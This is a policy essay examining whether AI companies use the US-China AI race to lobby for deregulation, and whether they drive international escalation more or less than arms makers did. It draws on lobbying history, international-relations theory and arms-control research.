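In early 2025 the White House asked for comments on what would become the AI Action Plan. OpenAI's reply mentions China more than 30 times, including in every policy proposal. The company wanted the government to speed up data centre construction, use more AI itself and let developers train on copyrighted material. It also wanted relief from state AI laws, which it said could undermine the economy and national security, and offered a voluntary partnership with the federal government instead.

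OpenAI warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". The wording is slightly dramatic, but the Chinese government announced much the same goal in 2017, so the warning is not obviously threat inflation. But an accurate warning doesn't show that each of OpenAI's proposals would do much to counter China's plans. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) singles out copyright as an example of OpenAI citing the race to oppose a specific regulation. A copyright exemption might help American developers keep up if Chinese ones train on books regardless of copyright. It would also save OpenAI from paying authors, whether or not China had any AI companies.

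In its reply, Google also described a "global AI competition" and asked Congress to override state laws on the most advanced models. Anthropic asked for more energy for data centres, warning that developers might otherwise have to move abroad, where authoritarian governments were already courting them. It also wanted federal agencies to remove barriers to rapid AI deployment. But both Anthropic and OpenAI proposed that the government develop the ability to test powerful models for security risks, so their requests were not only for less government interference.

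One way to sort such requests is to ask whether the company would still want the same thing if China had no AI industry.

| Who asked, and when | What they wanted | Would they want it without a Chinese AI industry? |
|---|---|---|
| Altman, 2017 | Billions in government money | Yes |
| Zuckerberg, 2018 | Lighter privacy rules and no break-up of Facebook | Yes |
| Scale AI and Palantir, early 2020s onwards | Military contracts | Yes, though with a weaker case |
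| Andreessen Horowitz, 2024 | Defeat of SB 1047 | Yes |
| OpenAI, March 2025 | Faster data-centre building, copyright exemptions, relief from state laws | Yes |
| Google, March 2025 | Federal override of state laws | Yes |
| American Edge Project, 2025 | Federal override of state laws | Yes |
| Nvidia, 2025 | Freedom to sell chips to China | No, as it would have few customers there |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Tighter chip controls on China | No |

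The requests that companies would make even without a race with China are all for money or for lighter treatment at home. The companies may sincerely believe that these policies would help the country too, but China was an argument for the policies and probably not the reason the companies wanted them. Nvidia's and Anthropic's requests are about China itself, so their lobbying bears more directly on relations between the US and Chinese governments.

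### Who promotes the race story

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who researches AI policy at Cambridge, made the best-known case against the story of an AI race with China in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025). He argues that a race needs at least two competitors who are trying to win. In a passage that *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes, he writes that the stronger versions of the story come almost entirely from the West and misdescribe how China develops and talks about AI. He adds that many of the people promoting them stand to gain through investments or looser rules. In his view, the actual race to AGI is mostly between American companies.

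*When the Chips Are Down* (2026), by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, traces how this story reached policymakers. It examines who made claims about China in testimony, advertisements and policy papers from 2017 onwards, and what they wanted from the government. Liu's article for Transformer, which draws heavily on the paper, shows that two rival groups used the race to argue for different policies. Under Biden, it was an argument for denying China advanced chips. Schmidt helped shape this strategy, as did researchers at RAND and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, two research organisations with funding from the foundation Open Philanthropy. Under Trump, people with ties to Andreessen Horowitz, Scale AI and Peter Thiel took over many key jobs, and the race became an argument for deregulating at home and selling American technology abroad. Trump revoked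 Biden's executive order on AI safety on his first day back in office. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model the same day, and David Sacks later said that its success proved Trump right.

That history is good evidence that the story is flexible and that people who spread it often benefit. It is weaker evidence that they changed policy, because Biden's and Trump's officials might have wanted to compete with China anyway. Hashim also edits Transformer, whose main funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), has close links to Anthropic. Liu discloses this in the article and criticizes both groups, so the connection is a reason to treat the findings with some care but not to dismiss them.

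Their case also rests on what China is doing. The Chinese government's main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence, and concentrates on using AI throughout the economy. In its five-year plan of March 2026, the government says only that China will "explore development paths" for general AI. It has made no concerted effort to bring the country's computing power together, which a serious state project to build AGI on the American model would require. The Chinese developer Zhipu had raised about $2 billion in all, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. But the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI, and the government could be pursuing it too while saying little in public.

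Abiri takes a different approach. He leaves aside whether there is a race and asks whether removing safety rules would help a country win one. He calls the belief that it would the "Regulation Sacrifice", and argues that it needs three things to be true:

1. A country that moves faster gains a lead that lasts.
2. Regulation slows developers down a lot.
3. The extra speed adds more to national security than the missing safeguards take away.

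Abiri thinks all three are false. He argues that leads don't last, since the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. He also argues that clear rules often help companies by reducing uncertainty, and that unregulated AI would make cyberattacks, biological weapons and eventually loss of control more likely.

Abiri's evidence is strongest on the first point, but the gap he cites comes from comparing public models on benchmarks up to early 2025, and a company may keep its best model to itself. Anthropic would also say that Chinese developers kept up partly by copying American models, which is an argument for stopping the copying. On the second point, much of the research he draws on concerns environmental rules, and a pollution standard may be a poor guide to a rule that delays a model's release. But a supporter of deregulation needs all three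 claims to be true, so Abiri has to be right about only one of them.

### The reply that competition is real

Many people who study the subject think "fiction" is much too strong. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes China as America's main competitor in AI, backed by state industrial policy, leading companies, a large scientific workforce and a huge home market. Ferguson (2026), a historian at Stanford's Hoover Institution, sees two barely controlled races, one between a handful of companies and one between the two superpowers. Chinese leaders also use competitive language. Abiri quotes President Xi Jinping telling the Politburo in 2018 to occupy the high ground in core AI technologies. He also quotes a prominent Chinese computer scientist who wrote in the party newspaper that AI was a strategic height over which major powers compete.

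Some of this disagreement is about what the race is for. He and Heeks, in *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative*, reviewed the academic and policy literature and found arguments for the Cold War comparison but also many ways to challenge it. Competition for customers, scientists and military advantage is well documented, but there is much less evidence that Beijing is racing to build AGI before Washington does. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, take the danger of such a race seriously but conclude that China does not yet seem determined to pursue one.

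Even if the competition is as intense as companies say, a government still has to decide which of their requests would help. The R Street Institute's *America Can Still Lose the AI Race*, for example, argues that China is gaining ground because badly communicated export controls and trade disputes have led other countries to push out American suppliers. If so, the remedy is a steadier trade policy, not exempting OpenAI from copyright law or a California safety law.

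### The calls for a slowdown in 2026

The view that AI companies use talk of a race with China to obtain deregulation became harder to defend in 2026, because several of those companies began asking for regulation. In June Amodei wrote that transparency laws were no longer enough and that the government should require technical tests of the most advanced models, as the Federal Aviation Administration does for aircraft. In July more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. IFP, a think tank, later drew up a plan to use the American dialogue with China to develop joint guidelines. In the same plan, IFP tells Congress to make sure that companies can build data centres in America, so it evidently saw no conflict between keeping a lead over China and negotiating with it.

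Outside pressure was growing too. On September 4 the New York State Assembly (2026) posted a letter calling on all the leading developers to negotiate a slowdown together and let third parties verify it. About a week later, Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* argued for slowing AI development and proposed a three-part plan for regulation. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, also backed the call. Amodei, himself the head of an AI company, blamed commercial incentives for a "race to the bottom", which was close to Ó hÉigeartaigh's claim that the race was really between companies.

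Trump answered with a slogan that the industry had spent years promoting in Washington. Rendall and colleagues record him declaring "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and adding that America was leading China and would stay ahead. By then, politicians could cite the race as a reason to refuse regulation even when leading developers were asking for it.

In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed a law that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies and let the government block risky training. A developer would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei still opposed a general pause, as he had in 2023, when he told Congress that pausing would hand power to America's adversaries. He also still wanted to keep advanced chips from China. *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who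 Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (Parekh, 2026) describes China and open-source AI as issues that divided Amodei and Nvidia's Jensen Huang throughout the year. Amodei treats the race as a reason to hold China back so that American companies can go more slowly.

Axios reported in December that David Sacks had called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry has shaped regulation to serve itself, usually at the expense of smaller competitors or the public. Critics who wanted more regulation had raised a similar objection in September. Karpf pointed out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei proposed slowing down. Karpf also doubted that the industry should police itself. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) thought Trump was foolish to say that no regulation was needed, but didn't want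 Anthropic and OpenAI to write the rules.

The charge of regulatory capture is partly plausible. A company with as much cash as Anthropic can easily pay for tests and host evaluators, while a start-up might struggle. Making every developer wait before using its best model for research may also help the leader stay in front. But the waiting rule would most often hold back the company with the strongest models, and the power to block training would go to a government that had already forced Anthropic to take its newest models offline in June. A company that only wanted to protect its lead could have asked for something less risky. Anthropic also accepted some delays before any law required them. It put off training its next model by at least six weeks and, as an experiment, began waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model in its own research to make AI more capable.

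Sacks's charge also doesn't fit well with the deregulation reading. Both treat companies as self-interested, but Sacks's charge implies that they will ask for regulation rather than fight it. Critics who switch between the two to fit a company's latest request can explain anything it does, so they can't predict much. Asking what a particular company wanted at a particular time is more useful.

### Which companies, and when

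The view that companies invoke China to obtain deregulation fits Meta best. Zuckerberg cited China in arguing against privacy and antitrust rules in 2018, and Meta helped fund the campaign against state AI laws in 2025. In August 2026, a month before his competitors backed a slowdown, he published an essay stressing the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". But slowing rivals goes beyond deregulation, because it requires hostile measures of some kind. The view also fits Andreessen Horowitz from 2024 onwards, although the firm is an investor and not an AI developer.

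Relief from state laws was an important part of what Google and OpenAI wanted in 2025, but it is doubtful that it was the main part. OpenAI's list also included data centres, copyright and government use of AI, and the company would probably have valued the energy and computing capacity at least as much. By September 2026 the heads of both companies' AI work were publicly supporting slower development. That was a real change in what they said, but agreeing with an essay requires little of them, and thirteen months earlier OpenAI's president had helped start a $100 million political fund with nearly the opposite aim.

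Anthropic has never been a good example of a company using the race to resist regulation. In 2025 it helped to pass transparency laws for AI developers in California and New York, the kind of state legislation that other companies wanted Congress to override, and in 2026 it supported a similar law in Illinois. Anthropic says as firmly as anyone that democracies must lead in AI, but it has used the race mainly to ask for tighter controls on what China can buy. That request does less than Meta's campaigns to weaken American regulation, but it does more to make American policy towards China hostile.

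The new Congress that meets in January 2027 may test the September endorsements. If Democrats bring forward a binding law for the most advanced models, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX will have to decide whether to lobby for it and whether to tell lawmakers again that regulation would let China win.

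## The argument that AI developers are weaker drivers of escalation

The case that AI developers drive escalation less than arms makers do usually has four premises:

1. AI developers gain little from military demand.
2. They lose from conflict.
3. They act on that interest.
4. Governments listen to them.

If all four are true, AI developers hold governments back. Even if they never argue for peace, or officials would ignore them, they may still drive escalation less than arms makers do. A company with nothing to gain from a military build-up lacks the motive that critics saw in the shipyards, so this weaker version of the case can hold as long as AI companies have no other reason to want hostile policies.

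### A calculation with made-up numbers

We can estimate how tension between states affects a company's revenue by multiplying each customer group's share of sales by the percentage change in that group's spending, then adding the results. Suppose tension raises military sales by 20%, cuts foreign civilian sales by 10% and leaves all other sales unchanged. The table applies these illustrative figures to two imaginary companies, one with roughly Lockheed Martin's dependence on military customers and one with roughly Anthropic's mix of customers.

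| Customer group | Arms maker | AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Military | 90% × 20% = +18% | 1% × 20% = +0.2% |
| Foreign civilian | none | 33% × −10% = −3.3% |
| All other | 10% × 0 = 0 | 66% × 0 = 0 |
| Change in revenue | +18% | −3.1% |

The arms maker gains under almost any assumptions because armed forces are nearly its only customers, but the AI developer's loss depends heavily on how its foreign customers react. The assumed 10% fall in foreign sales may be far too high. Anthropic's and OpenAI's foreign customers are mostly in countries on good terms with the United States, and they have no obvious reason to cancel over a quarrel between the United States and China. If foreign sales fell by only 0.6%, the military gain would cancel out the loss.

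Military sales could also grow much faster than 20% from such a small base. They would have to rise by 330% to make up for a 10% fall in foreign sales, but Anthropic's public-sector run rate rose by 300% between December 2025 and January 2026. The calculation is therefore good evidence that AI developers currently gain little from military demand, but rather weak evidence that tension short of war costs them much.

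It also leaves out what a company can gain from lawmakers. Suppose new safety rules would cost the AI developer 5% of its revenue, and it persuades lawmakers to drop them by talking about the Chinese threat. Even if its talk caused all of the tension, the company would lose 3.1% from it but save 5%, leaving the company 1.9% better off.

A real company might do even better, because it gets the full benefit of the rules it avoids but causes only a small part of the tension. If its talk caused a tenth of the tension, it would lose about 0.3% and still save 5%, so the talk would be worth trying even with a 7% chance of success. That low threshold matters because the industry's campaigns often fail, as when the Senate voted 99 to 1 against blocking state AI laws.

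The objection's weight depends on what the rules would cost, and the 5% is invented, like the other figures. Anthropic has supported several state safety laws, so it presumably expects them to cost it far less than that. Facebook in 2018 was trying to avoid privacy rules and a possible break-up, which could have cost it far more than 5%.

### Who still lobbies for war

Stephen Brooks, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, argues in *Economic Actors' Lobbying Influence on the Prospects for War and Peace* (2013) that no economic actors in advanced countries still favour war and lobby for it. This is a bolder claim than the one based on the calculation. Brooks was responding to several books that explained war and peace by the balance between business interests that push for peace and those that do not.

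Brooks argues that in the colonial era, a company that wanted foreign mines or markets might need its government to seize them, since a rival empire could shut it out. Today such a company can usually get the same access by buying or building a business abroad. He thinks the end of colonialism and the rise of globalisation have removed every mechanism that used to make companies lobby for war.

Brooks's claim supports the case for AI developers less than it seems to. He leaves out defence companies because they sell to governments, so he doesn't compare them with AI developers. He also studies war rather than security policy more widely, and most of what AI companies ask for is far short of war. Anthropic, for example, wants to keep advanced chips out of China and says it hopes for peaceful relations. Such a company could fit Brooks's claim and still help make American policy more hostile.

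The claim also depends on globalisation, which has changed a lot since 2013. Krugman (2026), in *Trade, Peace and War*, writes that large-scale trade can sometimes promote peace but can also create the potential for conflict, because governments can use other countries' dependence to coerce them. The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman call this weaponised interdependence, and in Foreign Affairs' *The Weaponized World Economy* they argue that the United States is now discovering what it is like to be a target of it. According to an article from CFR, the foreign-policy think tank, China's need for American semiconductors and America's need for Chinese rare-earth metals have made both governments more anxious. Cheung, in *The Bello-Economics Age*, describes Russia, China and the United States as preparing their whole economies for war.

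The old motive for conquest is still missing, since OpenAI could not gain Chinese customers by having the US Navy defeat China's. But when governments close markets, companies have more to gain from lobbying over who gets shut out. A company can therefore want governments to be hostile over trade without wanting a war.

### Bankers, exporters and open markets

Jonathan Kirshner's *Appeasing Bankers* (2007) may describe AI developers' interests better than Brooks does. Kirshner argues that bankers are unusually cautious about war because it brings debt, inflation and unstable currencies, which hurt finance whoever wins. His cases include American bankers before the war with Spain in 1898 and Japanese bankers between the world wars. AI developers share part of this worry. They have promised to spend enormous sums on computing and need either fast-growing revenue or willing investors to pay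 for it, so a war that frightened investors could hurt them badly even if they kept every customer.

But bankers' caution isn't always good for peace. Kirshner also studies France between the wars, where worries about the currency held back rearmament while Germany was becoming more dangerous. A business that opposes war may press its government to avoid measures that would deter one.

Kevin Narizny's *The Political Economy of Grand Strategy* (2007) gives less support to the view that AI developers want calm. Narizny studies Britain and the United States from the late nineteenth century to the Second World War. In his account, companies that did business in weaker countries tended to want their government to project power there, while those that sold to other great powers preferred law and cooperation. American AI developers sell to allies and hope to sell more in places such as the Gulf,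 but they sell almost nothing in China. By Narizny's logic, they should want Washington to have influence in the countries where they have customers, and should care much less whether it has good relations with Beijing.

Patrick McDonald's *The Invisible Hand of Peace* (2009) attributes peace more to open markets and private property than to the amount of trade. A government that owns much of the economy has its own income, so it depends less on taxpayers' consent and can more easily afford to fight. Protected industries also have less to lose when trade breaks down. Most AI developers are private companies, which on this view favors peace, but governments are taking a larger part in the business. State-backed funds have invested in Zhipu, and the US government collects a 25% tariff on the H200 chips Nvidia sells to China. These sums are tiny beside either government's budget, so for now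 McDonald's theory gives only a slight reason to worry.

Brooks's *The Political Economy of Security* (March 2026) is the broadest treatment. It examines sixteen ways in which economic conditions might affect terrorism, civil war and wars between states. Brooks finds that trade, economic development and globalised manufacturing sometimes promote peace and sometimes harm it. Rowe (2026), in a review with the same title, gives the example that global production might help weapons spread. Rowe reads the book as casting doubt on both the Marxist idea that capitalist competition makes war inevitable and the Enlightenment hope that commerce prevents it.

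Even if Brooks was right in 2013 that no company outside the defence industry lobbies for war, AI developers could affect the chance of war in other ways, so the argument about lobbying matters less. For instance, they have made advanced chips much more valuable, which gives rival governments more reason to deny each other access to them.

The general theory that trade keeps the peace is hard to test. CSIS's *How Trade Reduces the Risk of War* traces it to Montesquieu in 1748 and Immanuel Kant in 1795, and acknowledges that the causal link has been hard to establish. Countries that already get on well tend to trade more, so peace may cause trade as well as the reverse. On the eve of the First World War, Norman Angell argued that economic ties had made war between great powers too costly to pursue, and he was right about the cost, but they went to war anyway.

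### Dependence on Taiwanese chips

The strongest reason to think AI developers would lose from a war is that most of their chips come from Taiwan. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google use processors designed by Nvidia, Google, Amazon and others, but one Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures nearly all of them. A developer that switches from Nvidia's chips to Google's is therefore just as exposed. Samsung and Intel can also make advanced chips, but they couldn't quickly replace TSMC, because a new factory takes years to build and engineers have to rework a chip's design before another manufacturer can produce it.

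China could stop the factories without attacking them. Taiwan imports nearly all of its fuel, so a long blockade could leave the factories without enough electricity. It could also keep finished chips from leaving the island.

If a war cut off the supply of Taiwanese chips, those already in American data centres would keep working, so an AI developer's revenue would not disappear immediately. A developer with plenty of computing capacity might even be able to raise its prices while competitors lacked capacity. But investors value these companies for their expected growth, which needs new chips. Anthropic's commitments to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on computing by 2030 make sense only if somebody can produce the hardware. Arms makers need Taiwanese chips too, but far fewer of them, and their government would probably make sure they got some.

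Grinberg (2026), in *The paradox of wartime commerce*, gives a reason to expect smaller losses. She argues that policymakers wrongly assume trade stops in wartime, and so adopt costly strategies that do little to make their countries less vulnerable. Her correction is useful for many goods but less reassuring for advanced chips, which have obvious military uses and would have to be shipped out of the war zone.

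The economic costs of a war would also be uneven. Dartmouth's *How Undergraduate Research Reframed the U.S.–China Power Balance* (2025) describes a book in which Ben Vagle and Brooks argue that a broad economic cutoff during a conflict would hurt China significantly more than the United States. If they are right, Beijing has a strong reason to be careful, but officials in Washington may be willing to risk a confrontation that American companies would dread. A halt in AI chip production, however, may hurt Chinese developers less than American ones, because American export controls already keep most of the best Taiwanese-made processors from them.

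Even a company that would be ruined by a war may accept a policy that makes one slightly more likely. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that tighter chip controls would raise an AI developer's value by 1%, but would also raise the chance of a war that wiped out its value by half a percentage point. The expected loss is 0.5%, so its shareholders gain on balance. Everyone else who would suffer in the war bears the rest of the risk. Opposing the controls would be in the company's own interest only if it believed they raised the chance of war by more than one percentage point.

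An AI developer might also believe that the controls make war less likely, as Anthropic does. A company that fears a blockade could reasonably ask for friendlier talks, more American warships near Taiwan, or both. That fear should fade as TSMC makes more of its advanced chips in Arizona, where production has already begun. The United States would then be safer from a blockade, but AI developers would have less reason to care whether one happened.

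### Whether AI developers argue for calm

Anthropic warned its investors about a conflict over Taiwan, but in the same year it asked Washington for tighter export controls on China. OpenAI came closer to arguing for calm when it proposed a worldwide system of AI governance that China might join, though it also wants China kept out of American AI. Nvidia lobbied far harder than either for a less hostile trade policy. That fits the theory that companies act on their interests, since Nvidia had billions of dollars at stake in China. But Nvidia is a chip maker, so its lobbying doesn't support the claim that AI developers are weaker drivers of escalation.

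Brooks argues that companies that want peace stay silent because they no longer need to lobby for it. In his view, leaders can already see from the decisions of companies and investors around the world that war would be very expensive. For example, a president would know without hearing from Anthropic that stock markets would fall if China blockaded Taiwan.

If Brooks is right, we can't conclude from the developers' silence that they don't mind a war, but they also deserve little credit for restraining anyone. Leaders would be responding to the whole economy, where AI developers are one of many groups with something to lose. The developers' main contribution would be accidental, in that they have made a war more expensive for the United States by building so much of their business on Taiwanese chips and persuading so many other companies to rely on AI.

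An AI developer could sincerely fear a war over Taiwan and still spend nearly all of its lobbying budget on domestic rules. Apple, carmakers, banks and almost every other large business would also benefit from peace, so each has a reason to leave the lobbying to the others. A state AI law, by contrast, affects a few companies a great deal, and they can expect to keep most of what they gain by defeating it.

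### Whether governments listen

In the 1990s, American companies that wanted to do business in China seemed to have a lot of influence on American foreign policy. Robert Kagan's *Money Trap* (1997) called China's success in shaping that policy through American business "extraordinary". Kagan meant this as a warning, so he had some reason to overstate the influence. But Congress did grant China permanent normal trade relations in 2000, after a large campaign by business.

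By 2018 companies with interests in China were in a much weaker position. That year Congress passed the Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act, which gave the government more power to examine foreign investments for security risks. Most businesses that commented on the rules wanted them weakened, but they lost on nearly everything. Bauerle Danzman (2025), in *Securitized political economy, investment regulation and business influence in a geoeconomic era*, explains why. Once politicians have convinced others that an economic question is about national security, a company that objects looks unpatriotic. It also can't easily cite its own losses, because they show how closely it is tied to the rival country.

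Companies reported about $582 million in lobbying related to the law from 2017 to 2020, roughly half what they reported for two sets of tariffs in the same period. Only four of the 27 witnesses at congressional hearings came from technology or finance. The sponsor of the House bill said that some American companies needed to decide whether they cared about America's national security or China's. Individual companies mostly let their trade associations speak for them, and several of those associations eventually endorsed the bill.

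Business lobbyists won an important concession by getting government review of American investments abroad removed from the original bill. In return they had to accept stronger export controls, and in 2023 President Biden ordered restrictions on some investments abroad anyway. A former official told Bauerle Danzman that industry had "lost the overall war". In 39 of the 56 comments on the Treasury's detailed rules, commenters asked for changes to the exemptions for friendly countries and investors. In 30, they asked the government to drop or change the compulsory filings. The Treasury turned down most of these requests, though it agreed to leave anonymised medical data out of the rules.

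This is only one law, and Bauerle Danzman presents it as a first test of her theory rather than proof. Individual companies also struggled to estimate what the law would cost them, which made opposition harder to organise. Nvidia, by contrast, knew exactly what export controls cost it, fought them in public and eventually got permission to sell the H200. Public lobbying against a national security measure can therefore still succeed, at least with a sympathetic president.

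Anthropic's position is more like Motorola's in 2019, when the Treasury asked for comments on the final investment rules. Motorola, which competed directly with Chinese suppliers, was one of the few to ask for stricter rules, and it was unlikely to be called unpatriotic for doing so. An AI developer would risk its reputation in Washington by publicly arguing for easing tensions, but not by asking for tighter controls on China.

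Kirshner's history of bankers also shows that businesses and their allies can have a clear interest in restraint, act on it and still fail. American financiers did not prevent the war with Spain. In Japan, the finance minister Takahashi Korekiyo tried to hold down military spending in the 1930s, and army officers murdered him in February 1936.

Lobbying often fails on ordinary subjects too. Brooks cites a finding from *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), by Frank Baumgartner and four colleagues, that lobbying failed to change policy in 60% of 98 cases. This weakens the hope that AI developers will talk governments out of a confrontation, and it equally weakens the merchants-of-death thesis, which depends on arms makers having talked governments into one. If shipyards faced similar odds when they lobbied for more cruisers, they probably often spent their money for nothing, as they apparently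 did on William Shearer.

However, lobbyists didn't necessarily lose in that 60% of cases, since any who wanted policy to stay the same got what they wanted. The United States already has export controls on China and a very large military budget. An AI developer that wanted calmer relations would have to get those policies changed, while one that was content with them could leave them alone.

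## The argument that AI developers are stronger drivers of escalation

A company can worsen relations between states without intending to or profiting from it. AI developers might do so in four ways. They use private money to develop a technology that armed forces can adopt. Their civilian models can alarm a rival state as much as military ones would. Chinese officials also hear their warnings to Congress about China. And an international agreement to limit advanced AI would restrict their main product, so they may have more reason than most arms makers to oppose one.

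### Private money and military money

In 1922, the naval powers agreed to limit their own orders for battleships. No private customer wanted one, so shipyards stopped building them when navies stopped paying. Cancelling a warship programme today has much the same effect.

Governments pay for very little of the work on AI. The table compares American military requests with private spending plans.

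| Who planned to spend | On what | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Department, 2024 | AI | $1.8 billion |
| Defense Department, 2026 | Autonomous systems, mostly drones | $13.4 billion |
| Anthropic, yearly average to the end of 2030 | Mostly computing | more than $100 billion |
| Amazon, Alphabet and Meta, 2026 | All capital spending, largely data centres and chips | about $500 billion |

Anthropic's average spreads the $451.6 billion of commitments it expects to incur by the end of 2030 over a little more than four years. Adding it to the last row would count some money twice, because Anthropic rents computing from Amazon and Google. The categories also don't match exactly, since the military figures leave out secret programmes and Amazon's spending includes warehouses. But the three companies planned to spend nearly forty times what the department requested for autonomous systems.

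In February 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to drop Anthropic, and the government cancelled its contracts. In April, the company announced Claude Mythos Preview, which was much better at hacking than its earlier models. Anthropic must have done most of that work before the dispute, so the timing proves little by itself. But private customers and investors had paid for nearly all of the work, and they kept paying afterwards.

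When commercial customers fund AI development, a military build-up becomes cheaper, because adopting a technology costs an army much less than inventing it. If shipping lines had paid to develop naval guns in the 1920s, navies would have saved some money by cancelling cruisers, but the guns would have stayed on sale to any government that changed its mind.

Private spending can also speed up a rival country's progress. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) gives the example of o1, OpenAI's first model that reasoned at length before answering. OpenAI said little about its methods when it released o1 in September 2024, but competitors now knew that the approach worked, and DeepSeek released a similar model four months later. Some copying is more direct. Anthropic says that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges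 with its models. Arbel and Tokson contrast this with stealth aircraft, where the leaders kept their advantage for decades because it depended on factories and skills that were hard to copy. On this point the arms maker looks safer, since Lockheed Martin's work on stealth did much less to arm America's rivals.

One objection is that a data centre running programming assistants isn't a weapon. An army still has to buy the software, connect it to its own systems and train people to use it, and armies are slow at all of this. Most private investment in AI goes to products with no military purpose. The Chinese government also hasn't responded to American spending by pooling its country's computing power, as it might if it saw that spending as a military build-up.

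So private spending mainly affects how quickly and cheaply a build-up could happen, and governments still decide whether it does. The spending can also be stopped. The Commerce Department interrupted sales of Anthropic's newest models within days in June, and a government could restrict chips or electricity as well. But those measures hurt hospitals, banks and software companies along with the armed forces, so a government will be much more reluctant to use them than to cancel a cruiser. Investors could also stop paying. In *China's AI Strategy*, the Chinese political economist Di expects what he calls America's AI bubble to burst. If he is right, much of this effect will disappear, although the models already trained will remain.

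### A model that no army ordered

Anthropic built Mythos as a general-purpose model that was very good at programming, not as a weapon, but a model that can find and repair flaws in software can also help someone exploit them. The company gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could secure their software. Epoch AI (2026), a research group, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* It found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the previous trend, but no clear practical gain in finding them.

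A Chinese official who protects power stations from hackers would care little that Anthropic's customers are mostly private. The official would want to know what its Mythos model could do and whether American spies could use it. They apparently could in April, when the National Security Agency was reportedly using Mythos even though the Defense Department was still calling Anthropic a supply-chain risk. A rival would therefore have been wrong to take comfort from the company's quarrel with the Pentagon.

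Some evidence suggests that people in China compare these products closely. In *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建*, an essay on AI and global order, Zhou (2026) reports that GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese developer Zhipu, scored 84.5 on a test of finding software vulnerabilities, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos 5. Zhou offers this mainly as evidence that Chinese companies are catching up commercially. Elsewhere, though, Zhou mentions reports that American forces used generative AI to select targets in Iran, and takes the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic as a sign of deep disagreement in Washington over who controls AI. One essay can't show what the Chinese military thinks.

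The evidence is more direct on the American side. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were already using was for American developers to keep their lead, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese developer Zhipu lets anyone download GLM-5.3, so it has little control over who uses the model for hacking. Bessent treated commercial Chinese AI as a security threat, and his remedy was for American companies to make more powerful models.

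### Why AI is hard to limit by treaty

The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe have a theory of why countries manage to limit some technologies and not others. They start from the fact that nearly every weapon has a civilian relative, so calling AI dual-use doesn't explain much. What matters in their theory is how a technology scores on two measures:

- **Distinguishability** is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use. It depends on what the technology looks like, how people develop it, how armies deploy it and how quickly a civilian version can become a military one.
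- **Integration** is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology.

If the military and civilian versions of a technology look alike, governments need inspections to catch cheating on arms control agreements. But inspectors will see many other secrets if the technology is in use everywhere. Vaynman and Volpe examined 24 military technologies and found that agreements nearly always failed when both problems were present.

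| | Limited to a few uses | In use almost everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range ballistic missiles: governments agreed limits and could check them in several ways | Warships: governments agreed limits and relied on their own intelligence to check them |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear material: governments agreed limits and accepted intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, modern drones, anti-satellite weapons: governments agreed almost nothing |

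The battleships and cruisers of the 1920s were good candidates for a treaty. They had heavy armour and large guns that no merchant ship carried, so the naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 needed no inspectors.

Anti-satellite weapons were much harder to limit. President Jimmy Carter's administration tried to negotiate a ban with the Soviet Union from 1978. Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to include the Space Shuttle, which the Americans regarded as a civilian craft but struggled to prove wasn't a weapon. The Americans also suspected that Soviet satellites might carry weapons. In 1984 President Ronald Reagan's administration told Congress that inspections thorough enough to verify a ban could reveal too much about American military technology.

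Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to be at least as difficult. A model that guides a drone may look like one that guides a delivery robot unless an inspector can examine the software itself, and few governments or companies would allow that. They suggest that governments try to limit what armies do with AI instead of what AI they possess, though others could then respond to a violation only after it had happened.

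This theory is about stopping a build-up, so it can't show that AI developers start one. Countries also live with a lot of dual-use capacity without much alarm. American car factories could make tanks, as they did in the Second World War, but nobody treats a new car factory as a threat. However, re-equipping a car factory for tanks takes months, which gives other countries some warning, while an intelligence agency can use a civilian hacking model almost as soon as it gets access.

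AI may also be easier to monitor than the theory suggests. Training the most advanced models takes very large data centres and chips that few companies can make, so governments could try to count these facilities and chips. They would then know how much computing power a country has, but not how the country uses it.

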